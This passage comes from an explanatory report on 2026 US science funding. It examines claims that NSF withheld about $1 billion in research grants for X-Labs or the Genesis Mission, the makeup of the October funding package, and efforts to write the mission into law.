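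That argument is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on gains the mission has yet to demonstrate. Corporate spending also can't easily replace funding for basic research that has no obvious product. Gil himself told Wilkinson in November that a lack of funding was keeping the mission from having the impact it should.

### The missing money at NSF

The most serious accusation is that NSF held back about $1 billion from ordinary research grants to pay for a White House project. The published evidence points more strongly to X-Labs, a separate NSF programme, than to Genesis, which some accounts connect with the accusation.

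In May 2026, NSF announced X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative to help teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs turn discoveries into new technology. The agency planned to give perhaps half a dozen teams up to $300 million each over six years, but did not say where the money would come from. The 2026 budget contained nothing for X-Labs, according to van Deelen in the earth science magazine Eos.

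In an internal memo dated 18 June, which the journal Science published that month, NSF told staff in one unit of the mathematics and physical sciences directorate that their 2026 budget was $78 million, or 30 percent, below the 2025 level of about $260 million. Mervis reports in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that hundreds of basic research programmes faced cuts of 20 to 30 percent or more, although NSF's overall budget had fallen by only about 3 percent. His unnamed sources suspected that NSF wanted the money for X-Labs. NSF declined to comment.

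The memo also instructed staff to withdraw grant recommendations waiting for approval and to tell researchers nothing. By 15 June, NSF had made one-eighth as many new grants as by the same point in 2025, according to Grant Witness, a group that monitors federal research grants. Delay probably caused some of that shortfall, because units had waited five months to learn their budgets.

At the House science committee hearing on 22 July, the day of the summit, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants and large differences between the agency's planned and actual spending. Scientific American reports that Kratsios said he was not aware of the details and argued that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. He also said the White House does not choose individual NSF grants, and referred budget questions to NSF.

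UIDP gives a different figure, reporting that lawmakers at the hearing cited a Nature article alleging that about $1.5 billion in NSF money was going to White House initiatives "like the Genesis Mission". *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (2026), published in Nature on 20 August, states in its summary that $1 billion was withheld for "a special White House project". The lawmakers can't have been citing that article, because it appeared four weeks after the hearing.

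The two figures may well describe the same dispute. X-Labs is a six-year, $1.5 billion programme, so someone could easily have confused its full cost with the amount NSF was withholding in 2026. The lower figure is also consistent with the lawmakers' questions about nearly $1 billion and with rumours Mervis reported that NSF was withholding $1 billion or more.

No published account appears to trace the withheld money to Genesis. The case that it went to X-Labs is stronger, because that programme was large, new and unfunded when the cuts began, but it still rests mainly on insiders' suspicions. NSF could settle the question by publishing how much each programme received in 2026 and where the rest went.

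Genesis may still have added to the pressure on ordinary grants. In July, NSF announced $463 million for its cloud laboratories and data systems. If NSF paid for all of that from the 2026 budget, the awards used almost 6 percent of the $8.1 billion for research. That would be a normal choice for an agency, but it would leave less for other scientists.

The cuts may also conflict with Congress's instructions. A critic quoted by van Deelen pointed to language in the 2026 budget that barred NSF from cutting any directorate more than 5 percent below its 2024 level. The biology directorate reportedly lost $200 million. The limit applies to whole directorates, so a cut to one unit doesn't prove that NSF broke it, but taking $1 billion evenly from all eight directorates would reduce their combined budget by about 12 percent.

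NSF may have until 30 September 2027 to use the money it held back from fiscal year 2026, because its main research budget normally remains available for two years.

NSF has since invited proposals for more than $1.5 billion in foundational research across science and engineering, which it presented as proof that basic research remains a priority. This money is separate from both X-Labs and the withheld money, and NSF did not say whether any of it replaces grants that researchers lost in 2026.

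### What the October summit added

The federal share of the White House's October package of more than $6 billion for science was probably no more than about $2.3 billion, because at least $3.7 billion was not federal money.

Only part of that is easy to identify. Besides the $159 million for larger Genesis projects and the $96 million for early-career researchers, DOE announced a new graduate fellowship programme, according to Graham. It is unclear whether the White House also counted DOE's money for the cell-data project with Biohub. Agencies were already operating under the stopgap, so these announcements did not mean Congress had provided more money.

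Private support for X-Labs came to more than $310 million. This may reduce what NSF has to pay, but it would cover only about a fifth of a $1.5 billion programme.

The largest addition was $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from technology companies. Wilkinson reported in November that industry had committed a combined $2.5 billion to the mission. That suggests the October figure of $2.4 billion includes most of the $800 million in support that DOE announced in July, because the two would otherwise total $3.2 billion. The credits could save DOE a lot of money on computing, but it can't use them to pay graduate students or buy microscopes.

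### Writing the mission into law

Gil has spent much of 2026 asking Congress to make the mission permanent by law. By November he was giving lawmakers demonstrations and helping the relevant committees with technical questions. He told Wilkinson that the mission could not fully succeed unless Congress took ownership of it.

Congress does not appear to have passed such a law. In June the House science committee approved several bills that would put parts of the White House's AI Action Plan into law. The hearing charter mentions those bills in its discussion of the plan, but its section on Genesis lists no bill to establish the mission. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

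Even a law establishing the mission would not guarantee it any money. Congress usually authorises a programme in one law and funds it in another, and the funding can be much smaller than the amount authorised. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2027. The administration requested about $4 billion for that year, and the House draft provides $7 billion.
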